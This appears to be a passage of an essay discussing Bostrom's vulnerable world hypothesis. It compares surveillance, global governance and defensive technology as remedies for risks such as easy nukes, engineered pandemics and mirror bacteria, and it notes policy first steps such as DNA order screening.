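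The Course Correct argues that people worried about catastrophe have put too much into technology and too little into alliances, investigation and the political institutions that deal with threats, though it does not call for abandoning defence. The argument seems right for conflicts between states. It is less convincing for an airborne plague, because cleaner air would help whether or not diplomacy had succeeded.

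### Which cases each remedy could cover

| Case | Monitoring individuals | Global governance | Building defences first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Yes, if it is already running and very accurate | Needed so that every state takes part | Probably not |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly, since one miss may be enough | Needed to restrain states and close havens | Largely, if the disease is airborne and everyone has protection |
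| Safe first strike | No | Yes | Secure retaliation helps, but a shield may not |
| Software flaws | Partly, but not against foreign states | Partly | Yes, if users install the patches |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, while few laboratories could make them | Yes, through a common ban | Very little for plants and wild animals |
| Ozone loss or worse warming | Ordinary inspection is enough | Yes | Yes, through cheap substitutes |
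| An accident nobody foresees | No | Only if somebody finds the risk in time | No, though slowing risky work leaves more time to look |

Easy nukes are the hardest case for anyone who rejects the Panopticon, because no other remedy in the table would clearly work. Critics can reasonably reply that such a technology is too unlikely to justify the Panopticon, or that a world under total surveillance would be worse than the risk, but neither reply provides a defence against easy nukes.

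In practice the two remedies overlap. As first steps, Bostrom suggests background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, protection for whistleblowers and stricter checks on customers who buy biological supplies. He also wants more work on disease monitoring and air filters. A company that screens DNA orders both monitors its customers and protects everyone else, without anyone having to wear a camera. Screening works because making a pathogen from scratch still usually requires something that a fairly small number of companies sell.
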